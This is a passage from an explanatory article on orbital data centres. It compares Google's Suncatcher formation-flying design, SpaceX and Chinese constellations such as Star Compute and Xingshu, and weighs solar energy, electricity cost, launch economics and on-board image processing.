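Google has designed its network around this limitation. 新智元 reports that Google wants its satellites to fly only a few hundred metres to a kilometre apart, so that they can share one large job like the racks in a data centre. Much of the reason is that laser beams spread with distance. A beam from the eight-centimetre telescope in the earlier example is 20 metres wide after 1,000 kilometres, and an identical telescope at the other end catches only about one part in 60,000 of the light. At one kilometre it can catch most of the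 light, which allows a much higher data rate for the same power. However, the satellites have to hold a tight formation without colliding.

According to the same article, Starcloud and Cowboy Space treat each satellite as a separate machine. SpaceX intends to use laser links, but its satellites will be too far apart to share a computation. Google hasn't tested its approach in orbit yet. Planet originally announced two prototypes that would launch by early 2027 and fly in tandem with fast links. The single October satellite came first, and Google now plans to launch the pair in 2027.

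### Escaping the grid or processing data at its source?

According to Ling, SpaceX sees computing in orbit as a way round the Earth's constraints, while China hopes to process satellite data where it originates. The American companies' own statements fit Ling's view of the American aim. Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher* (2025) presents the project as a way to use the full power of the Sun for machine learning, and Elon Musk has called space the "only way to scale" data centres to meet future demand. NPR adds that opposition to new data centres is growing in the United States, and that they would not face protesters in orbit.

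Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* estimates that up to eight times as much solar energy is available in orbit as on the ground. This is plausible, because a square metre facing the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit receives about 33 kilowatt-hours a day, while a square metre on the ground in a temperate country typically receives four, after nights, clouds and low sun. A sunny desert receives considerably more, so the advantage of orbit is smaller there.

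But more productive panels don't by themselves make a satellite worthwhile. Running a 10-kilowatt computer for five years takes about 438,000 kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about 263,000 yuan on the ground, less than 1% of the 30 million yuan that ADA Space charges for an average satellite. Cooling and backup power would raise the ground cost, but it would still be far below the price of the satellite.

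The American companies' shortage of electricity where and when they want it is a better argument for orbital data centres than its price. A firm that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection might pay far more than the usual price for power. Computing in orbit would still require much cheaper launches. 快科技 reports Google's estimate that SpaceX's Starship rocket would have to fly about 1,800 times over ten years, carrying 200 tonnes each time, before orbital data centres made economic sense. Brandon Lucia, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that the cost and complexity of maintenance might be 10 or even 100 times greater in orbit.

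Processing images on the satellite that takes them doesn't depend on these savings in launch costs, because the customer is already paying for a satellite with a camera, and a modest computer makes its pictures useful sooner. S·AIDC-1, PEGA-SUS1 and much of Xingshu follow this plan. Xingshu is a network of about 1,000 satellites that Fudan University and a Shanghai company announced in July 2026, with services such as disaster warnings and ship monitoring. It would also rent out computing power by the hour, which brings it closer to the American idea.

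The contrast between American and Chinese projects is only approximate. Cowboy Space plans to process weather data in orbit under a research agreement with a US government agency. Deepak Sachdeva, whom the organizers of a September conference identified as the US Air Force's chief information officer, suggested testing orbital computing with reconnaissance equipment. China's Pearl Constellation has a gigawatt goal as ambitious as anything Google has announced.

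Star Compute makes both arguments for computing in orbit. Its satellites carry cameras and computers that could process the images on board, and the company wants to serve robots and AI programs on the ground. The ACN Newswire release also presents computing in orbit as an answer to growing limits on energy and space for data centres on Earth. Today's network has the computing power of about 25 H100s, which is too little to relieve those limits, and the 400 planned training satellites that might begin to do so are years away.

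Google is less hopeful about the timing. Beals told NPR that he doesn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than computing on the ground within five years. Group 02 will probably have reached the end of its design life by then.
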